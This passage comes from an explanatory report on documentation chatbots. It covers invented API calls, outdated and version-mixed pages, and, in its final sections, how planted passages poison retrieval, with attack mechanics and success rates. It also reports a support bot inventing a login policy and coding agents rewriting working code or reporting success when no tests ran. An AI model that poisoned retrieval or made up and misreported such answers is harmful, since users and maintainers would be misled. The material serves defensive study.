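Documentation helped least with altered functions, probably because the model reverts to an older form of the call that it learned in training, whereas a new function has no older form. GPT-4o mini, the strongest model overall, did worse on altered functions with the full documentation than with the note alone. With the documentation, 87 of its 128 programs used the change and ran, compared with 94 with the note. The difference is small, and Ashik and colleagues don't explain it.

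Self-checking is easy to add. After writing the program, the model had to verify that the old function was gone, that the new one had all its required arguments and no invented ones, and that the code would run. If any check failed, it had to rewrite the program. Among programs that adopted the new function, self-checking and an instruction to reason before writing together raised the share that ran from 66% to about 74%. Nearly all of the gain came from the check, with reasoning first adding less than two percentage points.

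Even with all this help, 195 of the 2,970 programs did not adopt the change. Of these, 42% ignored it completely, 16% used only the old function and 12% mixed old and new. In one case, GPT-4o mini was given documentation for NumPy's new function `unique_values`, but it called the older `unique` and used the new name for a variable. Another 781 programs adopted the change but did not run. About half of those misused the function, most often by passing it the wrong arguments. Most of the rest had syntax errors and other faults unrelated to the change, which shows how weak some of the models were.

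Functions that exist only inside a company's own project are harder still for models to call correctly. *Towards Mitigating API Hallucination in Code Generated by LLMs* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used code from Huawei to compare 100 calls to public libraries with 100 calls to functions specific to one project. Four small models from 2023 invented or misused a function in 13% of the public calls and 85% of the project-specific ones. When the researchers added a list of valid functions to the prompt, the error rate on the project-specific calls fell, but only to 44%, even though the prompt contained the right name.

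Ordinary retrieval did worse than that. On a larger set of 416 calls from 98 public Java projects, six models made errors in about 68% of calls without help and in about 55% when the program retrieved similar code from the same project. In one example, the right call was `willReact()`, but the code retrieved from elsewhere in the project did not show that name. The model wrote `getReact()`, which follows the usual Java naming pattern but did not exist.

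The same team then restricted which function names the model can write. Their program analyses the project to find which functions the code can call at the point where the model is writing, and at each step it lets the model choose only tokens that continue one of those names. If none of the names begins with `getR`, the model can't write `getReact`. Together with an outline of the related files, this cut the error rate to about 15%. The method requires control over the model's choice of each token, which builders who rent a model from a commercial service often don't have. It also can't stop the model from choosing a real function that does the wrong thing.

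These were small models, and larger ones remember and follow instructions better. But size alone does not remove the problem. Even with exact descriptions, the much larger DeepSeek-V3 improved only modestly on a simulated private library.

### Newer models

GPT-5, released in August 2025, is the newest model that any of these teams tested with documentation from a live search. Majdoub, Hamid and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code*, gave it and four open models 300 programming tasks taken from real programs that use LangChain and four similar frameworks, all of which change often. The researchers chose programs written or maintained after June 2025, so the models' memory of the frameworks was likely to be out of date.

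In the baseline, the model receives only the task. In the full system, a first run of the model lists the libraries it needs. A program then searches the web for their official documentation and extracts short examples and import lines (which load a library). The model writes the code, and the program compiles it and installs missing packages. Another run of the model then compares the result with the documentation and sends back corrections, usually once or twice. The table gives the errors in GPT-5's 300 programs.

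| Error | Task only | Full system |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out a necessary import | 29 | 22 |
| Importing something real from the wrong place in the library | 35 | 31 |
| Importing something that does not exist | 28 | 11 |
| Using an outdated form | 49 | 31 |
| Importing something and never using it | 27 | 9 |
| Total | 168 | 104 |

Majdoub and colleagues report a 38% reduction in errors, but that figure includes unused imports, which do little harm. Without them, errors fell from 141 to 95, or by a third. Inventions fell by more than half. Wrong locations hardly changed, which is surprising because the program extracts the very import lines that give these locations from the documentation. The open models made more errors at the start, and their errors fell by between 42% and 55%.

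The share of GPT-5's programs that counted as correct rose only from 81% to 85%. This is weak evidence for or against retrieval, because a program counted as correct if it compiled. Python compiles a program without checking that its functions exist, so code full of invented calls can pass.

The full system does much more than retrieve, so the researchers also tested DeepSeek-V3 with the system's parts removed one at a time. The model made 196 errors when given only the task and 114 with the full system. Without the documentation it made 177, so planning, compiling and checking prevented few errors by themselves. Without the final check it made 149. Retrieval was therefore the most useful single part, but adding retrieval alone would probably bring a smaller gain than the headline figure.

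There is less evidence for models from 2026. *LibEvoBench* included GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but its researchers gave the models the function descriptions directly, so the measured gains don't account for search errors. In one example, Majdoub and colleagues asked GPT-5.2, without giving it documentation, for a LangChain program that answers questions about a PDF file, and three of the program's import lines no longer worked. The newest models probably invent fewer functions than those in the older studies and use what they read better, but they still need documentation for anything that changed after their training.

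### When the answer is an explanation

A documentation chatbot mostly writes explanations, which can't be tested by running them, as code can, so people have to judge them. Nicoletti and Ciancarini (2025), in *Using LLMs and Essence to Support Software Practice Adoption*, compared a chatbot with and without retrieval on the subject of Essence, a standard that gives software teams a common vocabulary for describing how they work. The retrieval version drew on 22 guides, articles, books and slide sets, split at their headings into 461 passages. For each question, it combined embedding search with BM25 keyword search and passed up to four passages to the model.

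Four models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, answered 30 questions. Some questions asked for facts in the documents, and others asked the model to recommend a way of working or to describe a familiar practice in the standard's terms. Three experts scored the answers from 1 to 3 without knowing which model had written them or whether it had used retrieval.

Retrieval raised the average accuracy score of every model, by 0.09 to 0.34 points. The highest average with retrieval was 2.3 out of 3, so the experts still found plenty of faults. But on the factual questions, Claude's accuracy fell from 2.60 to 2.47 with retrieval, and on the requests for recommendations, GPT-4o's fell from 2.07 to 1.87. By design, the documents contained no clear answer to those requests, so the retrieved passages may have distracted the model. With ten questions of each kind, differences this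 small could also be due to chance.

The gains look modest beside the doubled and tripled success rates in the code studies, but the two are hard to compare because a program's output is either right or wrong, while an explanation can be partly right. The expert scores also reflect omissions and other faults, so they don't measure how many false statements retrieval prevented. The test used one small set of questions about a standard for organising work, not a code library. It supports little beyond the view that retrieval improves explanations on average.

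### Can a chatbot be free of hallucination?

None of the systems above came close to eliminating hallucination, including those that were given the right text by hand, though vendors sometimes present retrieval as a way to do so. To eliminate it, a chatbot would have to keep to the retrieved text whenever the search found the answer, and decline whenever the collection lacked the answer or the search missed it.

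Some narrower claims about preventing invented answers can be true. A system that only displays passages from the manual, without generating text, cannot invent a sentence. A chatbot that checks every function name in its answer against an index of the current code can keep out names that don't exist, although it may still recommend the wrong function or give it the wrong arguments. A vendor's low error rate may also be accurate for the questions the vendor chose. A buyer should ask what counted as a hallucination, how often the chatbot declined to answer, and whether the test included questions that the documentation does not cover.

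Questions that the documentation doesn't answer are common in customer support. One example comes from Anysphere, the company behind the Cursor code editor. In April 2025, users found that Cursor logged them out when they switched devices. Those who wrote to customer support received an email from "Sam", a chatbot, which described the logouts as "expected behavior" under a new login policy, as Goldman (2025) reported in *A customer support AI went rogue*. No such policy existed. According to eWeek, the email told one user that Cursor "is designed to work with one device per subscription".

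The story spread quickly among developers, many of whom work on several machines, and some said they had cancelled their subscriptions. Michael Truell, a co-founder of Anysphere, apologised on Reddit for an "incorrect response from a front-line AI support bot" and said the company was investigating a bug that logged users out.

Goldman's report does not establish whether the bot searched any documentation before it answered, and Anysphere did not respond to her request for comment, so the incident is not clear evidence that retrieval fails. Nor should the invented answer be blamed on a lack of retrieval, because the company was still looking for the cause of the logouts and its help pages are unlikely to have explained them. A search would probably have returned pages about accounts, subscriptions and logging in, which are related to the question but don't answer it. The models in *DeclineCraft*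 often failed to decline when they had passages like that.

Amr Awadallah, chief executive of Vectara, which sells companies tools to reduce hallucinations, also treats the problem as unsolved. After the Cursor incident, he told Goldman that the industry "absolutely must solve" hallucination in agents before businesses would adopt them widely. A better search would probably have changed little for the users who had been logged out. They needed a reply admitting that the bot had found no explanation, and then a member of staff who could look into the bug.

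## Outdated and mixed-version documentation

Cursor's support bot probably had no page that explained the logouts. A chatbot can also give a wrong answer when its search finds a page on the right subject, if that page describes how the software used to work or covers a release the user doesn't run.

Similarity search does little to prevent this. In the earlier example with two-number embeddings, the current Mailwren manual scored 0.96 against a question about failed messages, and the previous version's manual scored 0.936. The scores are close because successive manuals share most of their text. Suppose again that Mailwren 3.3 raised the default for `retry` in `send_batch` from 0 to 3, but that the index now holds both manuals. The two sections differ by one digit. A user who asks for the default doesn't know that digit, so nothing in her question favours either manual. *Self-Aware Vector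 Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, 2026) makes the same point with a policy that changes from "30 days" to "60 days". A question about the policy is almost equally close to both texts.

A search can return passages about other versions of the software even when the question names the version. *VersionRAG* gives the example of a question about how stable `assert.CallTracker`, a testing tool, was in version 15.14.0 of Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside the browser. An ordinary embedding search also returned passages for versions 14.21.3 and 16.20.2, and the 16.20.2 passage listed the tool as deprecated, meaning that developers should stop using it.

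### What can be wrong with a page

The simplest case is a page that nobody updated. In June 2018 the developers of glog, Google's logging library, renamed a build setting, but the installation page on the project's wiki kept the old name. Tan, Wagner and Treude reported the mismatch, and a maintainer deleted the page (*Detecting Outdated Code Element References in Software Repository Documentation*, 2022).

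A page can also be correct, but for a different version from the one the reader uses. The Mailwren 3.2 manual is still correct for everyone who runs 3.2 and misleads only people on other versions. Many companies support several releases at once, so they have to keep such pages.

Developers may also change something without recording it. If the 3.3 manual gives the new default but the changelog leaves it out, the old and new manuals are both correct. No passage mentions the change, though, so a question about when the default changed has nothing to match. If the 3.3 manual also leaves out the new default, only the code contains it.

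Version labels solve the problem with the 3.2 manual, but they would not have helped with the glog page, which was part of the project's live wiki.

### How much documentation is out of date

Tan and colleagues wrote a program, DOCER, that picks out the names of functions, files and settings in a project's README and wiki pages. It flags a name if the code contained it when someone last edited the page but no longer does. Of the 1,000 most popular projects on GitHub, 918 had documentation with names that the program could check. At least one reference was outdated in 28.9% of those projects and in 19.2% of the individual documents. The outdated references had been out of date for 4.7 years on average. Over the full history of 800 projects, 82.3% had contained an outdated reference at some time. Among Google's own public projects, which are generally smaller, 5.4% had an outdated reference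 when checked.

These figures miss some outdated pages, because the program detects only names that are no longer in the code. If the default for `retry` changes from 0 to 3, the name is still there and the program does not flag the page. The figures also count some correct documentation as outdated. Tan and colleagues reported flagged references to 15 Google projects. Four agreed, four replied that the documentation was fine, and seven had not answered. In one of the disputed cases, the developers had removed a setting from the code, but people with several versions of Python installed still needed it, so the page was correct for them.

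The files that developers write to instruct coding assistants, such as CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md, also go out of date. Treude and Baltes (2026), in *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, ran DOCER on these files in 356 projects, and it flagged references as stale in 23.0% of them. Most of those projects had only one flagged reference. One of the researchers checked 50 flagged items by hand and found only 32 clearly outdated.

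Documentation that falls behind the code tends to stay behind. *Documentation Drift in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) reports that after a coding agent changed a code file without updating the documentation, a later change to the same file updated the documentation within 90 days 24.0% of the time. The figure was 48.2% when the agent's change had included documentation.

### The Amazon outage of March 2026

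In March 2026 Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in one week, according to a Financial Times report relayed in Fortune (Roytburg, 2026, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*). One locked shoppers out of checkout, account information and prices for six hours. An internal document for a meeting about the outages had named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents going back to the third quarter. Someone deleted the reference before the meeting, according to the Financial Times, which had seen both versions.

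Amazon disputed this in a public statement, saying that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer had followed "inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki". Amazon called the underlying cause unrelated to AI, because its systems had allowed a user error to have a broader impact than it should have. It also said it had updated its internal guidance.

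The two accounts disagree about how much AI contributed to the outages overall. Documents that CNBC obtained, which Roytburg also describes, lend some support to the newspaper's account. In them, the senior vice president in charge wrote that safeguards for generative AI were not fully established and announced "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical systems. Amazon denies that it introduced new approval requirements.

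Amazon is the only source for the wiki account, and the company had an interest in a narrow explanation. It did not say which outage the advice contributed to or how the tool found the wiki page. The tool may have searched a vector store, matched keywords or opened the page directly, so the case is not evidence against any particular kind of search. It is also unclear whether the engineer could see which page the advice came from or how old it was.

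### What an old passage does to an answer

Like the altered passages in *ClashEval*, an outdated page can override a model's correct memory. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy where official guidance had reversed. It counted a failure only if the model answered correctly without any document and wrongly after reading the outdated one. When told to follow the document, four open models failed on 17% to 35% of the software questions and up to 91% of the medical ones.

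This was a harsh test, because the prompt also introduced the old document as the "most current" one. When the researchers removed both the label and the instruction in a separate experiment, one outdated document still overturned 30% of a Llama model's correct answers and 37% of a Qwen model's. Restoring the instruction raised the rates to 66% and 75%, while the label made no detectable difference. Instructions like Ericsson's, to answer only from the retrieved text, probably also make models more likely to give up correct answers. A newer model, GPT-5.5, gave up 74 of 83 correct medical answers in a smaller test.

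Weng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Hurts Code Completion*, tested how models respond to outdated code with and without the current version beside it. They took 17 cases in which the developers of popular Python projects had changed a function's arguments, and asked two small models to write code that called the function. With only the old version of the function in the prompt, one model wrote the outdated call in 15 cases and the other in 13. With no retrieved code, neither model wrote an outdated call, but they rarely wrote a working one either. With both versions in the prompt, most of the outdated calls disappeared, whichever version came first, even though nothing in the prompt identified the current one.

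The sample is tiny, but it suggests that indexing only the old page is far more dangerous than indexing both the old and current pages. That holds only when the user wants the current version, which the experiment's task always required.

### What each remedy needs

Most remedies depend on information that the builder has to collect in advance or get from the user.

| Remedy | What it needs | Where it falls short |
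|---|---|---|
| Filter passages by version | A correct version label on every passage, and the user's version | A page that nobody updated passes the filter |
| Put dates in the prompt | The date of the last real edit | A date does not show when a page stopped being right |
| Prefer newer pages | Reliable dates | Users of older releases get the wrong page |
| Ask which version the user runs | A user who knows, and labels to match the reply | Costs an extra exchange |
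| Check against the code | The code of the user's version | Code may contain faults, and some of it is not public |
| Retire old pages | Someone who notices that a page is wrong | People on older releases may still need it |

### Searching one version at a time

*VersionRAG* arranges the documents in a graph, a network of linked entries. A language model reads the first pages of each file and extracts the title and version. The program groups the files that are versions of the same document, links them in order, and sorts the documents by subject. It then splits each file into passages and links every passage to its version.

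The last step is to record the changes. The program takes them from the changelog if there is one. Otherwise it compares each version with the next, line by line, and a language model writes a short description of each difference. For Mailwren, one entry could be "the default for `retry` in `send_batch` rose from 0 to 3 in version 3.3", a sentence that neither manual contains.

A language model identifies which document and version a question concerns, and whether the question is about content, available versions or changes. For content, the program runs an ordinary embedding search on the passages of that version alone. It follows the links between versions to find which ones exist, and searches the stored changes to find what changed.

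The developers tested this on 100 questions about 34 files containing release notes for two software projects and successive versions of two parts of the Node.js manual. The table gives the number of correct answers with the strongest model, DeepSeek-R1 70B. Plain retrieval took the five passages most similar to the question. GraphRAG, the other method, has a language model extract things and relationships from the text and link them, but it does not put the versions in order.

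| Kind of question | Questions | Plain retrieval | GraphRAG | VersionRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What a document contains | 60 | 46 | 42 | 56 |
| Which versions exist | 20 | 7 | 16 | 20 |
| What changed between versions | 20 | 5 | 6 | 14 |
| Total | 100 | 58 | 64 | 90 |

Of the 60 questions about content, 20 asked about a particular version. *VersionRAG* answered all 20 correctly, and plain retrieval answered 11 (55%). By subtraction, *VersionRAG* answered 36 of the other 40 correctly and plain retrieval answered 35. Nearly all of *VersionRAG*'s gain therefore came from the version-specific questions, as expected if its design works as intended.

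The comparison doesn't show that a builder needs the graph to answer version-specific questions. *VersionRAG* answers them using an ordinary search with a version filter, and none of the competing systems had such a filter. A builder whose passages already carry version labels might get much of the gain with a few lines of code. The graph matters more for questions about changes. Ten of those questions concerned changes that no changelog recorded, and *VersionRAG* answered six of them correctly, GraphRAG one and plain retrieval none.

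The system's developers made the benchmark themselves and built its categories around the kinds of question their system handles. The benchmark is small, and in a group of ten questions a single answer moves the score by 10 points. The result also depends heavily on the model. With Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, the total fell to 55, against 47 for plain retrieval. The system needs files that give their version in the first pages. It doesn't connect versions to dates, so it can't answer a question such as which features were added in the third quarter of 2023.

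### Ciena's separate collections

Ciena, which makes networking equipment, has specifications for many releases, and the 59 documents in one test averaged 531 pages. *Question Answering for Multi-Release Systems* (Khamsepour, Cole and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot that stores each release's specifications in a separate collection, so that a search can't mix releases.

A language model first finds the release number in the question, treating both "R17.2" and "Rel 17.20" as Release 17.20. It then writes up to three versions of the question. One makes sense without the earlier conversation, one drops filler words, and one also drops the release number, because a relevant page may not mention it. The program searches the right collection with each version and combines the results. The model then cuts irrelevant text, ranks the rest and answers from the best three passages, or replies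 that it doesn't know.

On 88 questions about Ciena's own documents, which span several releases, the chatbot scored 92% for answer correctness and a baseline scored 72%. On 159 questions about requirements for aerospace and defence software, where versions played no part, the scores were 85% and 72%. The chatbot's average across the two sets was 88.5%, 16.5 points above the baseline. Llama 3 70B both wrote and graded the answers, but its grades on the Ciena questions agreed closely with those of the company's experts.

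Even the 20-point gain on Ciena's documents doesn't measure the value of handling releases, because the baseline also rewrote questions. The chatbot differed from it mainly in searching small passages but supplying larger ones, and in cutting irrelevant text. Khamsepour and colleagues also added each step on its own to a stripped-down chatbot. Rewriting the question raised correctness from 68% to 72%, the largest gain from any single step, while the full system reached 92%.

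### Why "newest wins" fails

If the user names no release, Ciena's chatbot searches the newest collection. That works for questions with the same answer in every release. The same approach would mislead a Mailwren user who still runs 3.2 and asks for the default number of retries. She would get the newest release's answer, 3, and assume that Mailwren resends failed messages, but her version stops after the first failure.

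Preferring the most recently edited page is worse still, because edit dates don't follow version numbers. If a maintainer corrects a typo in the 3.2 manual after 3.3 comes out, the corrected 3.2 page becomes the newest in the index.

A preference for recent text can also push aside the most relevant page. Xu proposes a score that gives similarity a weight of 0.35 and freshness a weight of 0.25, with freshness halving every 30 days. If the score's other two parts are equal, a manual section with a similarity of 0.96, last edited 90 days ago, gets 0.35 × 0.96 + 0.25 × 0.125, or 0.37. A changelog entry from today with a similarity of 0.80 gets 0.35 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 1, or 0.53, so it ranks first although the manual is still correct. Xu advises giving similarity more weight for stable material such as engineering reference. On an artificial test with policies, the full system put the right passage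 first for 62% of questions, twice the share for similarity alone.

Ahmed and colleagues also tried ranking documents partly by recency. With accurate dates, this cut the rate at which outdated documents overturned correct answers by 4.6 to 10 percentage points in medicine and law. They did not report a result for software. The gains were small when dates were missing, and wrong dates could favour the outdated text. An index that records only when it copied a page is likely to have that problem. *When Old Facts Return* (2026) reports that a model instructed to prefer recent statements can still pick the wrong value.

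A better rule is to match the date in the question to the period in which a text applies. *TimelyRAG* (Nam, Kim and colleagues, 2026) covers rules such as graduation requirements, where students who enrolled before 2021 may still fall under the old ones. It gives each clause a start and an end date. A clause gets no penalty if the date in the question falls between them, and otherwise the penalty grows with the distance to the nearer date. This improved a standard measure of ranking quality by up to 28.6%, though a language model had written the policy documents used in the test. For software, the equivalent would be a range of versions, such as "applies to Mailwren 3.0 to 3.2".

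### Telling the model when a page stopped applying

It is also useful to state in the prompt when old guidance stopped applying. Ahmed and colleagues gave models an old document and a question, and varied only the date on which the model was supposed to be answering, which fell either before or after the guidance changed. With dates alone, the answers changed little. When the prompt also stated when the old guidance stopped applying, Qwen2.5 72B switched to the current answer in all 50 cases and Llama 3.1 70B in 47. Smaller models improved less. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may draw the right conclusion from dates alone more often.

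A plain warning that the text is outdated can also help. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) removed such markers from an earlier benchmark to make the test fairer, and the accuracy of ordinary retrieval systems fell by up to 14 points. The result is a reason for documentation teams to put "Replaced in 3.3" at the top of every section of an old manual, so that the note is kept when the manual is split into passages.

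### Asking for the version

The program can filter by version only if it knows which one the user has. Sometimes it can tell from the edition of the manual the user is reading or, in a coding assistant, from the project's list of installed libraries. Otherwise, the chatbot can ask. None of the systems above does this, so there is no measurement of how much it would help. Asking before every answer would annoy people, so it makes sense to ask only when the search returns passages from different versions that give different answers.

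The reply has to reach the search and not just the model, because knowing the version alone did not help the models in *LibEvoBench*.

### Checking against the code

Code is the best evidence of what software currently does, but an assistant that reads it may still follow documentation that contradicts it. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file specified one convention and the code used another. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Codex CLI with GPT-6 Sol then added a feature to each. The agents followed the file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but mostly followed the file anyway. Codex CLI rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's tests then failed in 17 of those.

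Xu and Wu added one sentence to the user's settings telling the assistant to follow the existing code when documentation and code disagree and to report each inconsistency. The share of choices that followed the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%, and all tests passed.

They attribute the original behaviour to training, in which models learn to rank instructions above text that tools return. The software delivers the instruction file as an instruction and the code as the output of a tool. A retrieved manual page usually arrives as ordinary text, so it may influence a model less than these files did. The sentence also relies on the code being right, as it was in all 40 projects. If a manual correctly describes the intended behaviour and the code has a fault, an assistant following the same rule would copy the fault.

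### Correcting or retiring old pages

Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026), in *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, compared leaving an outdated line in place, correcting it and deleting it. They took three lines from the instruction files of public projects and had two models fix small faults in 732 runs. In one project, the file gave a test command for a folder that the developers had since moved. The agents tried the old folder in 78 of 80 runs. The command ran no tests, but the system reported success because of the way the agents shortened the output. The agents still fixed the fault in nearly every run.

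With the outdated command, Claude Sonnet 5.5 needed about two more steps, or a third more work, than with the correct one. Deleting the line did not reduce the work, because the model then had to work out how to run the tests. In the other two projects, the researchers could not detect any extra work.

Correcting a page is better than deleting it when someone knows the right content. Deleting outdated pages from a chatbot's index also removes pages that are still correct for people on older releases. A builder can instead label those pages with the versions they cover and filter them out for everyone else. A builder should delete pages that are wrong for every version, and the indexing job then has to remove their passages too.

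None of the agents that Mehtiyev and colleagues tested corrected the instruction file, so the next session would encounter the same error unless someone noticed and fixed it. Xu and Wu's added sentence may help, because with it both assistants reported the conflicts they found in all 160 runs. Maintainers could use these reports to find the pages that need fixing.

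## How planted passages get retrieved and believed

A *poisoned passage* is text that someone planted in a source to steer the chatbot's answer. Unlike an outdated page, it was never correct. It may contain nothing but a false claim written in the style of documentation.

To work, a planted passage must first rank among the top-k passages retrieved for the question. It must then lead the model to give the attacker's answer, even if other passages or what the model learned in training contradict it.

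### Reaching the top-k

In the earlier example with two-number embeddings, the question about failed messages had the embedding (0.8, 0.6), and a top-2 search returned the manuals for the current and previous versions of Mailwren. Suppose someone plants a passage with the same embedding as the question.

| Passage from | Embedding | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted page | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.6 | 1.00 |
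| Current manual | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 | 0.96 |
| Previous version's manual | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.8 × 0.96 + 0.6 × 0.28 | 0.936 |

The planted passage ranks first and pushes the old manual out of the top two, so the model gets one genuine passage and one false one. A second planted passage like the first would push out the current manual as well.

Genuine pages rarely match a question this closely, because people write them to explain the software. The planted passage doesn't need to match perfectly, which leaves room to include a false claim. In this example, it stays in the top two as long as its arrow points within about 20 degrees of the question's.

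Keyword search is no harder to manipulate. For the question "Why does send_batch deliver messages twice?", the genuine passage scored about 4.6. A planted passage of average length that uses each word of the question once gets about 4.5 from `send_batch`, "messages" and "twice". If 50 of the 1,000 passages in the index contain "deliver", which the genuine passage lacks, that word adds another 1.4 and the planted passage outranks the genuine one. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) reports that matching the question's wording explains most of the harm that planted text does to BM25 rankings. A small embedding model retrieved planted text of this kind for every question in both test sets. The tests covered only the search, not the answers.

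### PoisonedRAG

In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) designed an attack around the two conditions and tested it. Their attacker can add text to the collection but cannot read the collection or query the chatbot's language model. They took 100 questions with short factual answers from each of three public sets and chose a wrong answer for each, such as Tim Cook for "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?". For every question they planted five short passages written by GPT-4. Each passage had one part that matched the question and another that supported the wrong answer.

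The three collections held 2.7, 5.2 and 8.8 million genuine passages. The search gave the five best matches to PaLM 2, a large Google model from 2023. The *attack success rate*, the share of test questions on which the planted text achieves its author's aim, was 97%, 99% and 91%. Without planted text, the same system answered 70% to 83% of the questions correctly.

Zou and colleagues also planted each part alone. These are the results for the smallest collection:

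| What they planted | Planted share of the five retrieved passages | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Only the part that matches the question | 100% | 3% |
| Only the part that supports the wrong answer | 48% | 69% |
| Both parts | 96% | 97% |

Five planted passages can be enough even in a collection of millions, because the model receives only five passages. In the full attack nearly all of those were planted, so the model usually had no genuine passage to weigh against them. When the researchers gave the model more than five passages, some were genuine and the success rate fell. The 97% success rate therefore applies to an extreme case, in which an attacker controls almost everything the model reads.

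### One passage instead of five

Later attacks need fewer planted passages. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) argues that PoisonedRAG works only when planted passages outnumber the correct ones among those retrieved. It introduces CorruptRAG, which plants a single passage per question and presents the correct answer as outdated. Korn (2026), in *Architecture Matters*, gives CorruptRAG's original success rates on the smallest of the three collections as 95% and 97% for two variants. According to *One Shot Dominance* (2025), a single passage has to overcome both the agreement among the other passages and the model's own memory. Its attack, AuthChain, uses a chain of supporting evidence and an appeal to authority.

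Planted passages now commonly present a false claim as an update. In *ToxicRAG*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) had a model invent events that explain why the accepted answer no longer holds. One planted passage succeeded on 61% to 91% of questions, depending on the question set and on which of four small open models wrote the answer. But they indexed only 115 to 9,139 genuine passages, not the millions in the full collections. The smallest index held little more than one genuine passage per question, so the planted text had hardly any competition there. *PURPOSE* (2026) words the false update so that it doesn't openly contradict the older text. It was tested alongside earlier attacks on systems designed to resolve conflicts between passages, and had the highest success rate in 35 of 45 combinations of model, question set and system.

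A false update is especially plausible in software documentation because defaults do change. A passage that gives a new value for `retry` in Mailwren looks like an ordinary changelog entry, and it is reasonable for a model to use a newer value over an older one.

### What the attacker has to know

Most of these attacks assume that the attacker knows the question. Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 rephrase each question five times to test what happens when users word it differently. The attack's success rate fell from 97% to 87% in one test, from 99% to 93% in another and from 91% to 79% in a third, so the attacker needs to know the subject of the question but not its exact words. For documentation, the exact words are often easy to guess, because developers paste error messages unchanged and thousands of them ask how to install the same library.

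Other attacks don't target a single known question. *UniC-RAG* (2025) designs each planted text to work for many questions. Across four collections, the search retrieved planted text for 93.2% of the questions on average, and the attack succeeded on 81.2%. The attack in *POISONCRAFT* (2025) requires no knowledge of the question, its topic or the collection.

Zou and colleagues gained little from knowing which embedding model the chatbot used, because matching the wording of the question already worked so well. That knowledge mattered more in *Semantic Chameleon* (Thornton, 2026), which ran a test on 156,777 documents from a large network security vendor. Planted documents tailored with the vendor index's own embedding model ranked first or second in the search results, while those tailored to a different collection failed every time. The test had only three scenarios, but the embedding model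 was free and public, so any attacker could run it.

### Making the chatbot refuse

An attacker may want a chatbot to give no answer rather than a wrong one. *Machine Against the RAG* (2024) showed that a single "blocker" document can make a chatbot refuse to answer a chosen question. One method of producing such documents requires the attacker to query the target system, and the documents it produces are easy to detect. The paper leaves open whether one document could block a whole class of questions.

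In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) tested three attacks of this wider kind, which aim to make a chatbot refuse every question that mentions a certain name. Their success rates on one collection ranged from 0% to 99%. Two of the three did much worse than their inventors had reported, although the team had reproduced them faithfully.

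In software documentation, a blocker (a planted passage that makes the chatbot say it found no answer) could hide a security warning or make a competitor's product look undocumented. Users would have trouble noticing, because a well-built chatbot gives the same reply when the index really has no answer. The builder might not notice either, since the logged refusals would look like the ones the instructions ask for.

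### How much genuine text competes

Zhang and colleagues repeated many attacks under the same conditions, with GPT-4o mini writing the answers from five retrieved passages. PoisonedRAG succeeded on 62% of the questions from the collection where Zou and colleagues had reached 97%. Nearly all the retrieved passages were still planted, so the newer model must have followed them less often. The team then added more texts containing the correct answers, first a medium number and then a large one.

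| Attack | Original collection | More correct texts | Many more correct texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 62% | 11% | 3% |
| CorruptRAG, fluent version | 88% | 50% | 20% |
| Three attacks that cause refusals | 59–87% | 1–5% | 1–4% |

In the original collection, a search without planted text usually returned five passages, only one of which contained the correct answer. The other four were merely related, and planted text easily displaced them. When more correct texts were available, several ranked above the planted ones and corroborated each other.

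This also explains why retrieving more passages (a larger top-k) does not reliably help. On the original collection, most attacks stayed effective no matter how many passages the search returned, because the additional ones seldom contained the correct answer. On the enlarged collections, a larger k brought in more planted passages but also more correct ones, and the attacks mostly did not become more successful.

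Documentation resembles the original collection more than the enlarged ones. The default for `retry` appears on the reference page for `send_batch` and perhaps in one tutorial. Writers of good manuals avoid repeating facts because repeated facts are harder to keep up to date. As a result, a planted passage often competes with only one page.

### Splitting, re-scoring and keyword search

Many early tests left out steps that a working chatbot performs between the index and the model. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2026) added two of them, splitting documents into passages and re-scoring the best matches. The PoisonedRAG attack succeeded on 84% to 93% of questions without these steps and on 12% to 17% with them. Splitting often separated the text that matched the question from the text with the false answer, and a re-scorer ranks a passage higher if it answers the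 question by itself.

Nie and colleagues got around the protection by designing planted text that still makes sense after a cut and also appeals to re-scorers, which brought the success rate back to about 90%. Their main version assumes the attacker can experiment with a re-scorer similar to the target's. Their tests used passages of at most 512 characters. Many documentation chatbots use much longer ones (LangChain's had up to 4,000 characters), so a short planted text would survive splitting whole. *Confundo* (2026) likewise reports that splitting breaks up the planted text of earlier attacks, and warns that builders who test with those attacks may overestimate their systems' security.

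Re-scoring can also help the attacker. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can It Reach the Generator?*, studied attempts to push a product to the top of a shopping assistant's recommendations by editing its description. Earlier tests had assumed that the search would return the edited page. When Yin and colleagues ran the search, about a fifth of the edited pages fell out of the first ten results because the edit had made them a worse match. When the search did return the page, four of the seven kinds of edit led the re-scorer, a small language model, to move it from tenth place to about third. Edits that an algorithm had optimised token by token worked from start to finish less than 2% of the time. Edits that a language model had written in fluent prose held up best.

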